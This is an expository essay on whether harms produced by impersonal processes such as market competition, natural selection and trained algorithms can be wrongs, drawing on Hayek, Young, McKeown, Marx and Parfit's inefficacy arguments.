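# Harm that nobody intends: markets, algorithms and human responsibility

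## What counts as an impersonal process, an unintended harm and a responsible person

People can suffer serious harm from an arrangement that nobody set up to hurt them. Competition among firms can deplete a natural resource, an arms race can leave every side less safe, and software that ranks or prices things can disadvantage people its makers never thought about. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree over whether such harm is a wrong that somebody has to answer for or a misfortune like bad weather.

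In an invented example, forty families fish a lake with one boat each, and the lake can replace 400 tonnes of fish a year, or ten tonnes a boat. A better net would let a family land twelve tonnes, and the extra two would pay off a debt. Once all the families have bought one, the yearly catch is 480 tonnes and the stock shrinks. Fish become harder to find, so a family now needs the better net just to land what it used to. Some years later the fishery collapses. No family wanted that, and a family that had kept its old net would have reduced the overfishing by a fortieth.

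The decline of the lake is an impersonal process, meaning that no single person's or organisation's aims determine its direction. It is also an optimising process, which is a separate idea.

### Optimising processes

An optimising process repeatedly keeps or strengthens whatever scores higher on some measure, whether or not anyone chose that measure. It needs variants, a measure on which some score higher, and feedback that makes the next round start from those. On the lake, the nets vary, income is the measure, and the feedback is that families copy neighbours who earn more.

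Feedback is the main reason a very specific and improbable result can come about without planning. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels that has to show one particular phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels blindly once a second can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait falls to about ten minutes, although every spin is as blind as before. An outcome that looks designed is therefore poor evidence that somebody designed it. Not every kind of sorting qualifies as such a process. Arthur excludes a stack of ever finer sieves, which leaves only the smallest beads at the bottom, because no new kinds of bead appear along the way.

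Natural selection is the oldest example. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The principles don't specify what the individuals are, so Lewontin could apply them to molecules, cells and whole populations. One of his cases is cancer, in which some cells divide faster than the normal cells around them and eventually crowd them out, regardless of what is good for the patient. He also remarked that biologists widely accepted selection above and below the level of the individual with almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution applies to markets, where it is easy to tell a story about selection.

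In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) describes a market in which firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. If thousands of travellers left Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road had petrol stations, the only people still moving before long would be on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. Alchian grants that real firms plan, and that they also imitate each other's successes, which is the market's equivalent of heredity, but the selection would go on without the planning. Long survival does not prove that a firm was good at anything, because luck alone can produce it. Alchian borrows a model in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, each pair playing until the loser of the first toss draws level. At a toss a second, eight hours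 a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

Alchian's most telling example concerns wages. Suppose that wages rise and every employer says, truthfully, that the firm has not adjusted its workforce. The economy can still end up with fewer workers per machine, because firms that rely heavily on labour now have higher costs and are likelier to fail. A piece of bookkeeping from evolutionary theory, the Price equation, shows how this is possible. In the form that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses, it reads:

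change in the average of θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

θ is some trait and w is the relative success of whoever has it, scaled to average one. The covariance term, Cov(w, θ), is the change that comes from some holders of the trait doing better than others. The expectation term, E(w Δθ), is the change that comes from holders changing the trait themselves. Suppose five firms have four workers per machine and five have two, so that the average is three. Three of the labour-heavy firms close, and the average among the seven survivors is about 2.6. No survivor changed its ratio, so the expectation term is zero. The covariance term accounts for the whole change, which therefore could not be discovered by asking the surviving managers what they decided.

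Trained algorithms get their behaviour in a similar way. A program of this kind contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training software scores the program's outputs with a loss function, which measures how far they are from the wanted ones, and then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new s = s − η∇L

where s stands for the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the size of the step. Random samples of training data supply some variation. The fit with natural selection is looser here, because the slope steers the changes while mutations are blind. Arthur compares training to selective breeding and includes it "mostly to stimulate ideas". Frank goes further and derives natural selection and most training methods from a single formula, while describing that formula as a notational way of dividing up change and no empirical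 hypothesis. The likeness is one of form, then. It does not tell anyone how fast a given market will move or whom it will hurt.

What separates these processes, for moral purposes, is where the measure came from.

| Process | What varies | Measure | Feedback | Who chose the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Survival and reproduction | Offspring resemble parents | Nobody |
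| Selective breeding | Inherited traits | The breeder's preference | The breeder picks the parents | The breeder |
| Market competition | Firms' products and methods | Realised profit | Survival and imitation | Nobody in particular, though laws and taxes change what pays |
| Trained algorithm | Parameters | The loss function | Small steps that lower the loss | The developers |

A company that trains its software to win clicks has chosen what the software optimises for, so the software by itself is an optimising process but hardly an impersonal one. The wider process is more impersonal if several companies compete, those that train for clicks take the audience, and the rest copy them or close. Each company chooses what to train for, but competition determines which choice survives.

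Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* offers a test that doesn't require an agent. A system is optimising if it moves towards a small set of end states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so after someone disturbs it. A ball in a valley passes because it rolls back when pushed. Billiard balls in motion fail because shifting one by a few inches changes where they all come to rest. For a harm that nobody can stop alone, the test is to remove one participant. If one boat leaves the lake, the decline continues. Flint also asks how small a change would redirect the system. Altering a few memory registers can give a robot a new goal, but no change that small will send the ball elsewhere. An algorithm with a replaceable loss function is close to the robot. Markets seem to lie in between. In Alchian's example, moving the petrol to another road changes the pattern of traffic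 although no traveller has changed course, and whoever can move the petrol has a power that the travellers lack.

### Harm, wrong and intention

To harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to a person's interests and distinguished it from a wrong, which gives the person a legitimate complaint against somebody. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, argue that most writing about algorithms conflates the two. An earthquake harms people but cannot wrong them, though a builder who put up shoddy houses can. An attacker may be badly injured when the victim fights back, yet have no legitimate complaint. Likewise, a worker may lose a great deal when an automated system picks them for a layoff, but if the choice was justified, the employer has not wronged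 them. There are also wrongs without harm, such as reading a friend's diary and never telling anyone.

"Worse off than otherwise" needs careful handling. Diberardino and colleagues mention the pre-emption problem, in which an event that prevents something worse does not count as a harm because the person would have fared even worse without it. Collective processes raise another difficulty, because the size of the harm depends on the comparison. If every family had kept its old net, the lake would still have a fishery, so the harm done by the whole process is the loss of that fishery. The harm done by a single participant is close to nothing, since the lake would be in almost the same state if only one family had kept its old net. Both comparisons are correct, but an argument that switches between them will go wrong.

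A person intends an effect if they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. They merely foresee it if they expect it without aiming at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be impermissible to cause the same harm as a means. The principle does not give anyone general permission to cause harm they foresee. A family that overfishes in order to bankrupt a neighbour intends the damage. A family that has seen the falling catch figures and buys the net anyway foresees it. A third family may never have thought about it. The last two both do unintended harm, but the case for blaming each is different.

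### Causing harm, being to blame and having a duty

*Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person clearly caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what would follow.

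The phrase "in a way that mattered" adds nothing in ordinary cases, since a driver who could have braked could also have spared the pedestrian. It matters on the lake, where every family could have kept its old net but no single family could have saved the fish by doing so. Much of the dispute over collective harm is about whether blame requires both the power to act otherwise and the power to prevent the harm. Philosophers also disagree about whether it requires the power to act otherwise at all. In an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, Black is ready to make Jones do something if Jones wavers, but Jones does it unprompted. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet seems responsible. Critics ask how Black could be sure in advance what Jones would do unless Jones's choice was already determined, in which case they would not grant that Jones was responsible. The example has little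 bearing on the lake families, since they could have acted otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he ignored a sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about how much he has to foresee. Some require a belief that Mary might break her arm, others only a belief that someone might get hurt. This disagreement matters a good deal for impersonal processes, because a fisher can seldom tell which year the stock will fail or whose children will go hungry, but can easily see that somebody will suffer if everyone buys the net.

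"Should have known" is the disputed half of the condition. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is to blame for his ignorance only if it resulted from something he did earlier, fully aware that it was wrong. This test would excuse a large share of the people we ordinarily blame. Their opponents point to a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she was not thinking of the allergy at the time.

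Large organisations also raise the problem of many hands: when many people each contributed a little to a harm, it is difficult to find anyone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the standard example in computing, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Some philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions.

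Blame looks backward, to what a person did. Responsibility can also look forward, as a duty to help put things right, and a person can have that duty without being to blame. Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (2023), gives the example of parents whose child has damaged something. We do not blame them as if they had done it themselves, but we expect them to apologise and to help repair the damage. Goetze draws partly on Iris Marion Young, whose term structural injustice stands for unjust disadvantage that many people produce while following accepted rules. (Philosophers also call a theory of blame "forward-looking" if it justifies blaming people by the good effects of doing so, which is a different idea.)

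### Three ways for humans to take part

Humans can take part in a process in three ways. They can carry it out, as the crews who haul the nets do. They can supervise it, as a warden would by approving or refusing each day's catch. Or they can provide the labour or demand it depends on, as people who buy fish do.

People can carry out a bank's lending decisions, supervise them or apply for loans, and a bank can have one of these kinds of involvement without the others. If software decides on loan applications by itself, nobody at the bank carries out the decisions. The bank may add supervision by appointing an officer who can override the software, often called a human in the loop. Even without the officer, the bank still needs people who want to borrow.

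Each kind of participation bears on responsibility differently. Someone who carries out a step has acted, so we can ask what they knew and whether they could have refused. A supervisor can stop a particular output, but this power is of little use without understanding. One Therac-25 operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety, and so failed to notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient. People whose labour or custom a process depends on may decide nothing about it. They can withdraw, but this usually has an effect only if they do it together. The fishing on the lake would stop if nobody bought the fish, but losing one customer makes no difference.

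Four questions can then be asked about any impersonal process:

1. Can it cause harm, in the sense of leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been?
2. Is that harm a wrong, or only a misfortune?
3. Is anyone responsible for it, whether by being to blame or by having a duty to help put it right?
4. Does it change any of these answers if humans carry out the process, supervise it or are needed by it?

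## Philosophical arguments on whether an outcome nobody intended can be a wrong

Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from any human design. In 1776 Adam Smith described investors who seek only their own gain and, led by an invisible hand, promote a public benefit they never intended. Nobody needs to be held responsible for a benefit, but the fishery in the invented example of the lake collapsed in much the same way, and the families who lost their living may well ask whether anybody has wronged them.

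### Hayek's argument

The best-known case for answering no comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, a work whose second volume first appeared in 1976. It concerns the shares of income and goods that people end up with in a market, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only human conduct can be just or unjust. A state of affairs can be so only if someone is responsible for bringing it about or allowing it to come about.
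2. Nobody intends or foresees the share that a market leaves each person with.
3. Market shares are therefore neither just nor unjust.

Hayek accepts that markets hurt people. A shopkeeper whose customers go elsewhere may suffer great harm, but a rule against causing such harm would end everyone's freedom to choose whom to buy from. On this view, the shopkeeper has no legitimate complaint against anybody.

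Hayek compares the market to a game partly of skill and partly of luck. Players can object to cheating, but it makes no sense to object that honest play produced the wrong winner. He also argues that undeserved losses are useful. Suppose cheap imported cloth halves what a skilled weaver can earn. The weaver has done nothing to deserve this, but weavers learn from the lower income to look for other work, and young people learn not to take up weaving. An authority that paid people by merit would remove this signal, and it could not work out a substitute, because the facts behind the price are scattered among millions of people.

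Hayek admits that the way the market shares out benefits and burdens would often be very unjust if somebody had allocated them deliberately. His argument therefore depends heavily on nobody having done so. In a 1976 lecture in Sydney, which the Centre for Independent Studies published in 1979 as *Social Justice, Socialism and Democracy*, he said, "There can be no distributive justice where no one distributes."

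Jacob Levy, in *Social Injustice and Spontaneous Orders*, traces the first premise to the oldest Western understanding of justice, which is giving people what they are due, as in paying a debt. Levy is sympathetic to Hayek and thinks this is the core of justice but not all of it. He argues that we can also judge the order that emerges from many people's conduct. Cowen (2020), in *Hayek's Appreciative Theory and Social Justice*, reports the philosopher Adam Swift's reply that people can obviously be responsible together for what their political decisions produce or permit, and that sharing a responsibility does not remove it.

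A critic may not need to reject the premise, because Hayek's version of it is quite broad. Lister (2011), in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice*, points out that Hayek starts with results that someone brought about or allowed, but two pages later refers only to results that someone intended or foresaw. The conclusion follows only if nobody can be responsible for allowing a result that nobody intended or foresaw. But we often hold people responsible for such results. A landlord who never has the boiler checked neither intends nor foresees that the fumes will poison a tenant, but we would hold the landlord responsible for allowing it.

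Whether the second premise is true depends on how specifically one describes the result. Many people could have predicted that imports would impoverish some weavers, even though nobody could have predicted that this weaver would lose half her income in this particular year. Hayek's point about prices depends on people's ignorance of such details. But only ignorance of the general result would clear them of having foreseen the harm, and that is much rarer.

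### Rules that people keep although they know the effects

Legislators can often predict how a rule will change market results. Lister cites examples from the political theorist David Miller: laws against discrimination in hiring, the rights of landlords and tenants, consumer protection and bans on price-fixing. All of them change who gets what without abolishing the market. People choose between such rules together, so the choice counts as conduct even by Hayek's standard.

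Haeffele and Storr make the same point in *Beyond Hayekian Equality* (2023), using Hayek's comparison with games. A short player may have little chance at basketball however fairly the referee applies the rules, but this matters less if the player can take up chess. When everybody has to play the same game, the same people may keep losing, and the organisers could change the rules, as they have in golf and American football. Haeffele and Storr's real examples include American zoning and housing laws designed to keep minorities from owning homes in certain neighbourhoods. Their earlier article, *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2019), argued that any thorough critique of social justice has to deal with rules that predictably favour some groups over others.

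Haeffele and Storr claim little more than that an unequal result is a reason to find out what other rules would do. Such a result does not prove that the rules are unfair, since tall people would win at basketball under most rules. Hayek agreed that lawmakers should correct laws with a built-in bias, but he preferred to treat the positions people already hold as the result of accident and to stop favouring anyone from then on.

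Hayek's account of how markets arose raises a further difficulty. He writes that nobody intended or foresaw the effects on particular people when market institutions first appeared, but that people then permitted the institutions to continue after finding that they improved the prospects of all or most. Permitting something to continue is a decision made in light of its effects so far. Suppose the lake has a council with the power to limit each boat to ten tonnes. In the first year of the new nets, nobody has added up the catch, so the overfishing is nobody's decision. Once the council has read that the families are landing more than the lake can replace, doing nothing becomes a decision. The council still doesn't aim at the collapse, but it allows it, which is enough under Hayek's first premise.

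The reply only works if somebody is able to act. Hayek holds that a state of affairs which nobody can change may be good or bad but cannot be unjust. Suppose instead that the forty families live in forty villages with no common authority. No one then has the authority to permit or forbid the overfishing, although the families could in principle meet and agree on a limit. Hayek seems to think that people who could act together, but have no arrangement for doing so, do not allow what they fail to prevent. He grants that governments and other organised groups can act justly or unjustly, but holds that society as a whole is not an organisation and cannot act for a purpose.

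This depends heavily on the distinction between organised and spontaneous orders. Timothy Sandefur, on Cato Unbound (2009), argues that the distinction depends entirely on the observer's point of view. A price cap looks like interference to someone who studies only the market, but like another unplanned result to someone who studies the lobbying that led to it. Adam Martin, in *The Mantle of Justice*, defends Hayek by sorting his friendly critics into three groups, one of which holds that people create and modify spontaneous orders on purpose. Martin thinks two of the three groups have misunderstood what Hayek meant by a spontaneous order.

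Hayek has another argument, which does not depend on the meaning of "unjust". To make incomes fit a pattern, somebody would need the power to direct what people do, and Hayek asks whether it is moral to subject people to such a power. He also thought that governments which tried would have to control more and more, until they approached totalitarianism. Lister takes this to be Hayek's real argument and finds the slippery slope implausible. He also notes that Hayek accepted a state income for people who cannot support themselves in the market, and so did not share the strict libertarian view that nobody may be forced to help others. *Hayekian Social Justice* goes further and derives a welfare state with capitalist markets from Hayek's own principles. Hayek's case is stronger when he asks what a nurse should earn compared with a butcher, or a coal miner compared with a judge, which appeals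 to social justice have never settled. But a critic does not need to rank every occupation by pay to say that nobody should have to sleep in a car.

### Sandy and structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young built her account on a case of this sort. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) describes Sandy, an imagined single mother of two. A developer has bought the run-down building where they live and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, and the two buses there and back take more than three hours a day, so she looks for an apartment closer to work. An agent listens to her and goes out of his way to arrange viewings. The few apartments near the mall cost too much, and the bus journey from the ones she can afford is just as long, so she spends her savings on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy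 is about two years.

After two months Sandy settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work. The children will have the bedroom, and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. The landlord, like most landlords in the area, wants a deposit of three months' rent. She has spent that money on the car, and she now faces homelessness.

Young concludes that Sandy suffers a structural injustice, one that comes from the way people's positions and choices fit together and not from what one of them did to her. In Young's view, Sandy isn't at fault, because she works steadily, looks after her children and follows the accepted rules. Nor is her situation bad luck like being struck by lightning, because anyone can predict that a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit building will have too few decent cheap homes, though not who will go without one. Renters, buyers, lenders,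 developers and planners together produce the shortage by behaving normally.

Young uses "structure" to include laws, the positions people occupy, such as tenant and owner, and habits of thought, such as the belief that suburbs are better places for children. People who act on that belief move to the suburbs, shops and good schools follow them, and the belief becomes truer. A structure also includes the physical results of earlier decisions. Sandy's commute, for example, depends on where planners long ago chose to put the roads and railway lines.

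The step from "socially caused" to "unjust" needs more support than Young provides in the lecture. She acknowledges that some people might contest the judgement, but assumes it for the rest of the essay. In a footnote she adds that she has no space to defend the distinction between social causes and bad luck, though she thinks it is important. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) gives a reason for the judgement: nobody should live in deep insecurity about housing, least of all in a rich society where other people benefit from the practices that caused it. The injustice then depends on a claim about what people are owed, which Hayek would reject and which an account of how the shortage arose cannot establish.

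If a wrong is something that gives a person a legitimate complaint against somebody, it is also unclear whom Sandy has a complaint against. She has none against the agent. Young thinks people call such cases misfortunes because they cannot find a culprit. She believes that those who take part in the process share a duty to change it, although they are not to blame for it. Sandy's complaint would then be about what these people do next. Without such a duty, calling her situation an "injustice" would only mean that it is very bad and has social causes.

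### Structural harm that may not be unjust

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff accepts Young's concept but holds that a harm can be structural without being an injustice, even if such cases are rare. In his chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, eds., 2024), he gives structural injustice four elements: a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as an injustice. The fourth element requires a separate argument. If millions of people start to shop online, hundreds or thousands of businesses may suffer, but it is at least debatable whether anybody has treated them unjustly, especially those that still make a decent profit. Households that burn fallen wood from the forest can fill a town with harmful smoke even though nobody sells the fuel or gains from the pollution.

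Wolff suggests several conditions that could turn such a harm into an injustice, and doesn't claim that the list is complete. The harm may fall on people who are already disadvantaged through no choice of theirs. It may upset legitimate expectations, as when families move to an area for its buses and the operator cuts the service at short notice. Or it may be grossly out of proportion, as when a small and otherwise sensible change to the tax code puts certain small firms out of business. Sandy fits the first description. If the lake families all started equal and all bought the net, they don't obviously fit any of the three, and their loss looks more like the smoke case. Their children have a stronger claim of injustice, since they will inherit an empty lake and had no say.

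Wolff also doubts that a harm is unjust only if somebody else benefits. Young's later definition, in her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), describes processes that threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while widening other people's opportunities. But one group can lose a great deal while nobody gains much, just as a thief may sell a treasured heirloom for very little. Wolff thinks people have strong reason to act together even against a harm that falls short of injustice, so the town should deal with its smoke whether or not the smoke is unjust.

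Wolff suggests an explanation for why unjust arrangements last. Most practices have side effects. A practice changes when these hurt people with the power to change it, but tends to stay when they hurt only other people, often without anyone in power noticing. Over time the surviving practices are those that suit the powerful, although nobody selected them for that purpose. This is an optimising process in the sense of the previous section, with the comfort of powerful people as the measure. Wolff offers it as a plausible mechanism, without data on how strong it is. If it is common, a rule's long survival is weak evidence that the rule is good for everyone, which weakens Hayek's remark that people kept market institutions because they improved the prospects of all or most.

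### Pure, avoidable and deliberate cases

In the same collection, the political theorist Maeve McKeown argues that Young overlooked how much more some participants can do than others, and therefore divides structural injustice into three types.

| Type | Do powerful agents intend it? | Is it foreseeable? | Can anyone put it right? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No, short of changing the whole social structure | Climate change, possibly |
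| Avoidable | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | The housing shortage that threatens Sandy |
| Deliberate | Yes, because they benefit | Yes | Yes, but they keep it going | Sweatshop labour |

On housing, McKeown relies on the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have lawyers and 90 per cent of tenants do not. By Desmond's account, a South Bronx legal aid programme for families prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases between 2005 and 2008. Some of those families would presumably have kept their homes anyway, so the figure overstates the lawyers' effect, but it is still hard to argue that nobody could have done anything. Virginia Mantouvalou, another contributor, points to legal rules that seem legitimate but make workers easier to exploit. She tells the real story of Marcell, who tried to work, get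 off welfare and earn a degree but was kept in poverty by the state's own bureaucracy.

The avoidable type covers exactly the results that somebody allows, which Hayek's first premise includes but his conclusion leaves out. It matters who allows them, and McKeown names both governments and landlords. A landlord who charges less helps one tenant, but McKeown herself writes that no single person's action will change the structure of the housing market at any given time. A legislature can change that structure. The case for calling Sandy's situation avoidable is therefore much stronger as a complaint against the state than against the owner of one building.

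McKeown classes sweatshops as a deliberate case because, she argues, multinational clothing companies lobby, write weak codes of conduct and set industry standards to keep labour cheap. They may not get exactly the result they want, since other people's actions interfere, but they are aiming at it. If she is right, someone does intend this harm. McKeown doubts that there are any pure cases. Her one candidate is climate change, because dealing with it may require replacing an economic system that depends on endless growth. But climate change fits her definition badly, because scientists have foreseen it for decades.

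The table has no row for a harm that everyone foresees and no existing agent can prevent. The lake without a common authority is an example, as are many arms races. People can see the harm coming, so it isn't pure, and nobody has the capacity to remedy it, so it isn't avoidable in McKeown's sense. Her three types don't settle whether the participants have a duty to create an agent that could remedy it.

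### Capitalists under competition

Karl Marx thought that the people at the top of the economy were not in control of it either. In *Capital* (1867) he wrote that competition subjects each capitalist to the laws of capitalist production as an external, coercive force. Wolff explains that a producer who pays workers more than the going rate will most likely go out of business. In an invented example, a mill sells £100,000 of cloth a year and spends £95,000, half of it on wages. If the owner raises wages by a fifth, costs rise by £9,500 and the mill loses £4,500. If a law raised wages at every mill, the owners could all charge more for their cloth, as long as no cheaper cloth came in from elsewhere. Every owner might prefer higher wages at every mill but be unable to bring them about alone, a predicament that the essayist Scott Alexander later called "Moloch".

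Competition constrains some people more than others. A mill owner can sell up and live on the proceeds, while a weaver who leaves has to find another mill. McKeown, following the sociologist Margaret Archer, holds that structures penalise some choices but don't force anyone to avoid them. Owners can act against their own interests, and some do. So Marx's point excuses an owner only to the extent that the alternatives were ruinous, and someone would have to check this for the particular firm and year.

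Writers disagree about whether the market dominates the weavers, and perhaps the owners too. Philip Pettit, whose work revived the republican idea of freedom as not living at another's mercy, holds that only an agent can dominate, which includes a company or a government but not a system. Wolff tends to agree, writing that domination, at least in the standard case, seems to need a dominator, though deprivation does not. Moishe Postone, a historian and interpreter of Marx, argued instead that the domination peculiar to capitalism is abstract and has no ruling person or class at its root. Haeffele and Storr report a related argument by Jessica Whyte, that people who accept the discipline of the market are in effect submitting to it.

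McKeown's own account falls somewhere between these views. She borrows the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's example of a teacher, whose power to grade depends on parents, universities and employers taking the grades seriously. In the same way, a landlord's power over a tenant depends on courts and police. The landlord does dominate the tenant, but that power comes from the routine cooperation of people who may have nothing against the tenant.

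A kinder landlord may let Sandy stay, though she would still be living there at the landlord's discretion. A kinder mill owner facing the same competitors will pay about the same wage. Tenancy law can therefore limit the landlord's power directly, while the pressure on wages will continue until something changes for all the mills. Writers who think domination requires someone who dominates can accept all of this and say that the weavers are unfree in some other way, or merely poor. Hayek agreed with Marx that nobody controls the market, but he drew nearly the opposite moral, since freedom for him means that we partly "entrust our fate to forces which we do not control".

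### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about words

Hayek and Lister disagree about how far a government can reshape market results without ending up in control of everything, which is a factual question. Western European countries have regulated rents and built public housing for decades while remaining democracies, which counts against Hayek's prediction. This does not show that such policies solve the problem, and Young remarks that many people like Sandy live in other advanced industrial societies too. Whether clothing companies keep wages down on purpose and whether a lake council had read the catch figures are also factual questions. Evidence could settle such questions, at least in particular cases.

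Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Jude Browne, who edited the collection with McKeown, suggests that untraceability could be a defining feature of structural injustice. On that definition, a harm that someone has traced to a company's policy is an ordinary injustice with a party at fault, while McKeown would still call it structural. The two could agree about everything that happened in a sweatshop and still classify it differently. The question whether domination needs a dominator is partly of this kind. So is the question whether Sandy suffers an "injustice" if no individual has wronged her, provided that both sides agree on what other people ought to do about it. If they disagree about that, the dispute is about what people owe each other, and neither defining the terms nor studying the housing market will resolve it.

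As in the lake example, people can mean different things by "harm" because they make different comparisons. Sandy is worse off than before the developer bought her building, and probably worse off than she would be in a city with more public housing. She may well be better off than she would be in a society without a housing market. Hayek usually makes this last comparison when he writes that the market improves the prospects of all or most people. Young compares Sandy's city with the same city under different rules. Both comparisons can be correct, but only Young's is relevant to whether the city should change its rules.

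## Philosophical arguments on the duties of a participant who cannot change the outcome

A city changes its housing rules only if many people vote, lobby or organise for the change, and each of them can say that the result will be the same without their help. The families on the lake can say much the same about their nets. Much of the philosophical argument about people in this position goes back to a few pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

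McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, restates Parfit's two examples. In the first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and presses a button that gives the victim a thousand electric shocks at once, for eight hours. Nobody could feel one of these shocks alone, but a thousand together are agony. In the second, each torturer's button sends a single shock to every one of the thousand victims. All the torturers press their buttons, so the victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes a difference that any victim can feel. These are the Harmless Torturers, and Parfit thought they act just as wrongly as the torturers in the first example.

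Parfit offered two explanations of why each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. If the full agony counts as 1,000 units, each torturer adds one unit to the pain of each of a thousand victims, the same total as torturing one person. The second is for people who believe that a pain nobody can notice is no pain at all. They can still say that the torturers together cause great suffering, and that each acts wrongly by being one of them.

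The explanations lead to different conclusions about a further example, the Single Torturer. A thousand people are about to suffer as much pain from natural causes as 999 of the shocks would cause them, and one man adds the last shock. Many people think he does nothing wrong, and in 1984 Parfit recommended the second explanation because it did not require them to change their minds. In a later printing he said that he preferred the first, since he could not see why it should matter whether the rest of the pain came from other people or from nature.

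McMahan agrees that collaboration is irrelevant but doubts that the total pain a person causes is all that matters. Suppose that the shocks are just perceptible, and that each of a thousand people gives one shock to each of a thousand victims whom nobody else shocks. A million people then feel a slight annoyance. Each culprit causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer, but has surely done something less bad. McMahan concludes that it also matters how large a harm to a particular person the act contributes to. By this reasoning, taking two extra tonnes from a failing lake is worse than taking them from a healthy one, whether the lake is failing because of other boats or a disease.

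The torturers know what they are doing and have no good reason to do it, while a fisher has a debt to pay. The examples therefore support only a limited conclusion, that the smallness of an effect is not enough to excuse it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, states the more general puzzle, the inefficacy problem. It arises whenever two things are true of some choice:

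1. If enough people made the choice, they could avoid or reduce a serious harm.
2. It does not seem that one person's making it, on any given occasion, will itself make a difference.

The problem is to explain what reason anyone then has to make the choice. Some philosophers answer that the second statement is false, even if it seems true. Others accept it and look for a different kind of reason.

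People sometimes overlook the difference they make. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, gives the example of someone who argues that a problem will still exist whatever they do, when what they do affects how bad it gets. Suppose the lake can lose 800 tonnes of fish before the fishery collapses. Forty families who together overfish by 80 tonnes a year will reach that point in ten years. If one family keeps its old net, and nobody else catches the fish it leaves, the overfishing falls to 78 tonnes a year and the collapse comes about three months later.

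### A small chance of a large effect

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each argued that a choice which will probably change nothing can still have a large expected effect, meaning the average of its possible effects weighted by their probabilities. Their usual example is buying a chicken from a factory farm. Suppose a shop reorders chickens 25 at a time, and the farm rears 25 more birds for each order. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but every twenty-fifth one triggers an order. For a customer who has no idea how many birds the shop has sold since its last order, the sum is:

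expected effect = (1/25 × 25 birds) + (24/25 × 0 birds) = 1 bird

The customer doesn't need to know the size of the order, because it cancels out of the expected effect. Norcross guesses, for the sake of argument, that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken. If each of them used to eat 25 birds a year, the industry then produces 250,000 fewer birds a year. One person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that cut, so the expected effect is 25 fewer birds a year, the same number that person used to eat. Kagan concludes that buying the chicken is wrong if the suffering of one bird outweighs the pleasure of one meal.

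Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this reasoning is invalid because people often know something about how far away the threshold is. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. Buying one shirt would therefore add one shirt to the expected print run only if the buyer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales from 18,000 to 18,001. Given the sales record, the chance is far smaller. If it were one in a billion, the expected effect would be five millionths of a shirt.

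Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar slack, which he calls buffers. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their budget allows, take whatever price they get, and feed the herd less in a bad year. These buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. Budolfson also points out an odd implication of judging purchases only by their effects: farmers could make it harmless to buy their meat by breeding and wasting so many extra animals that no single purchase could make a difference.

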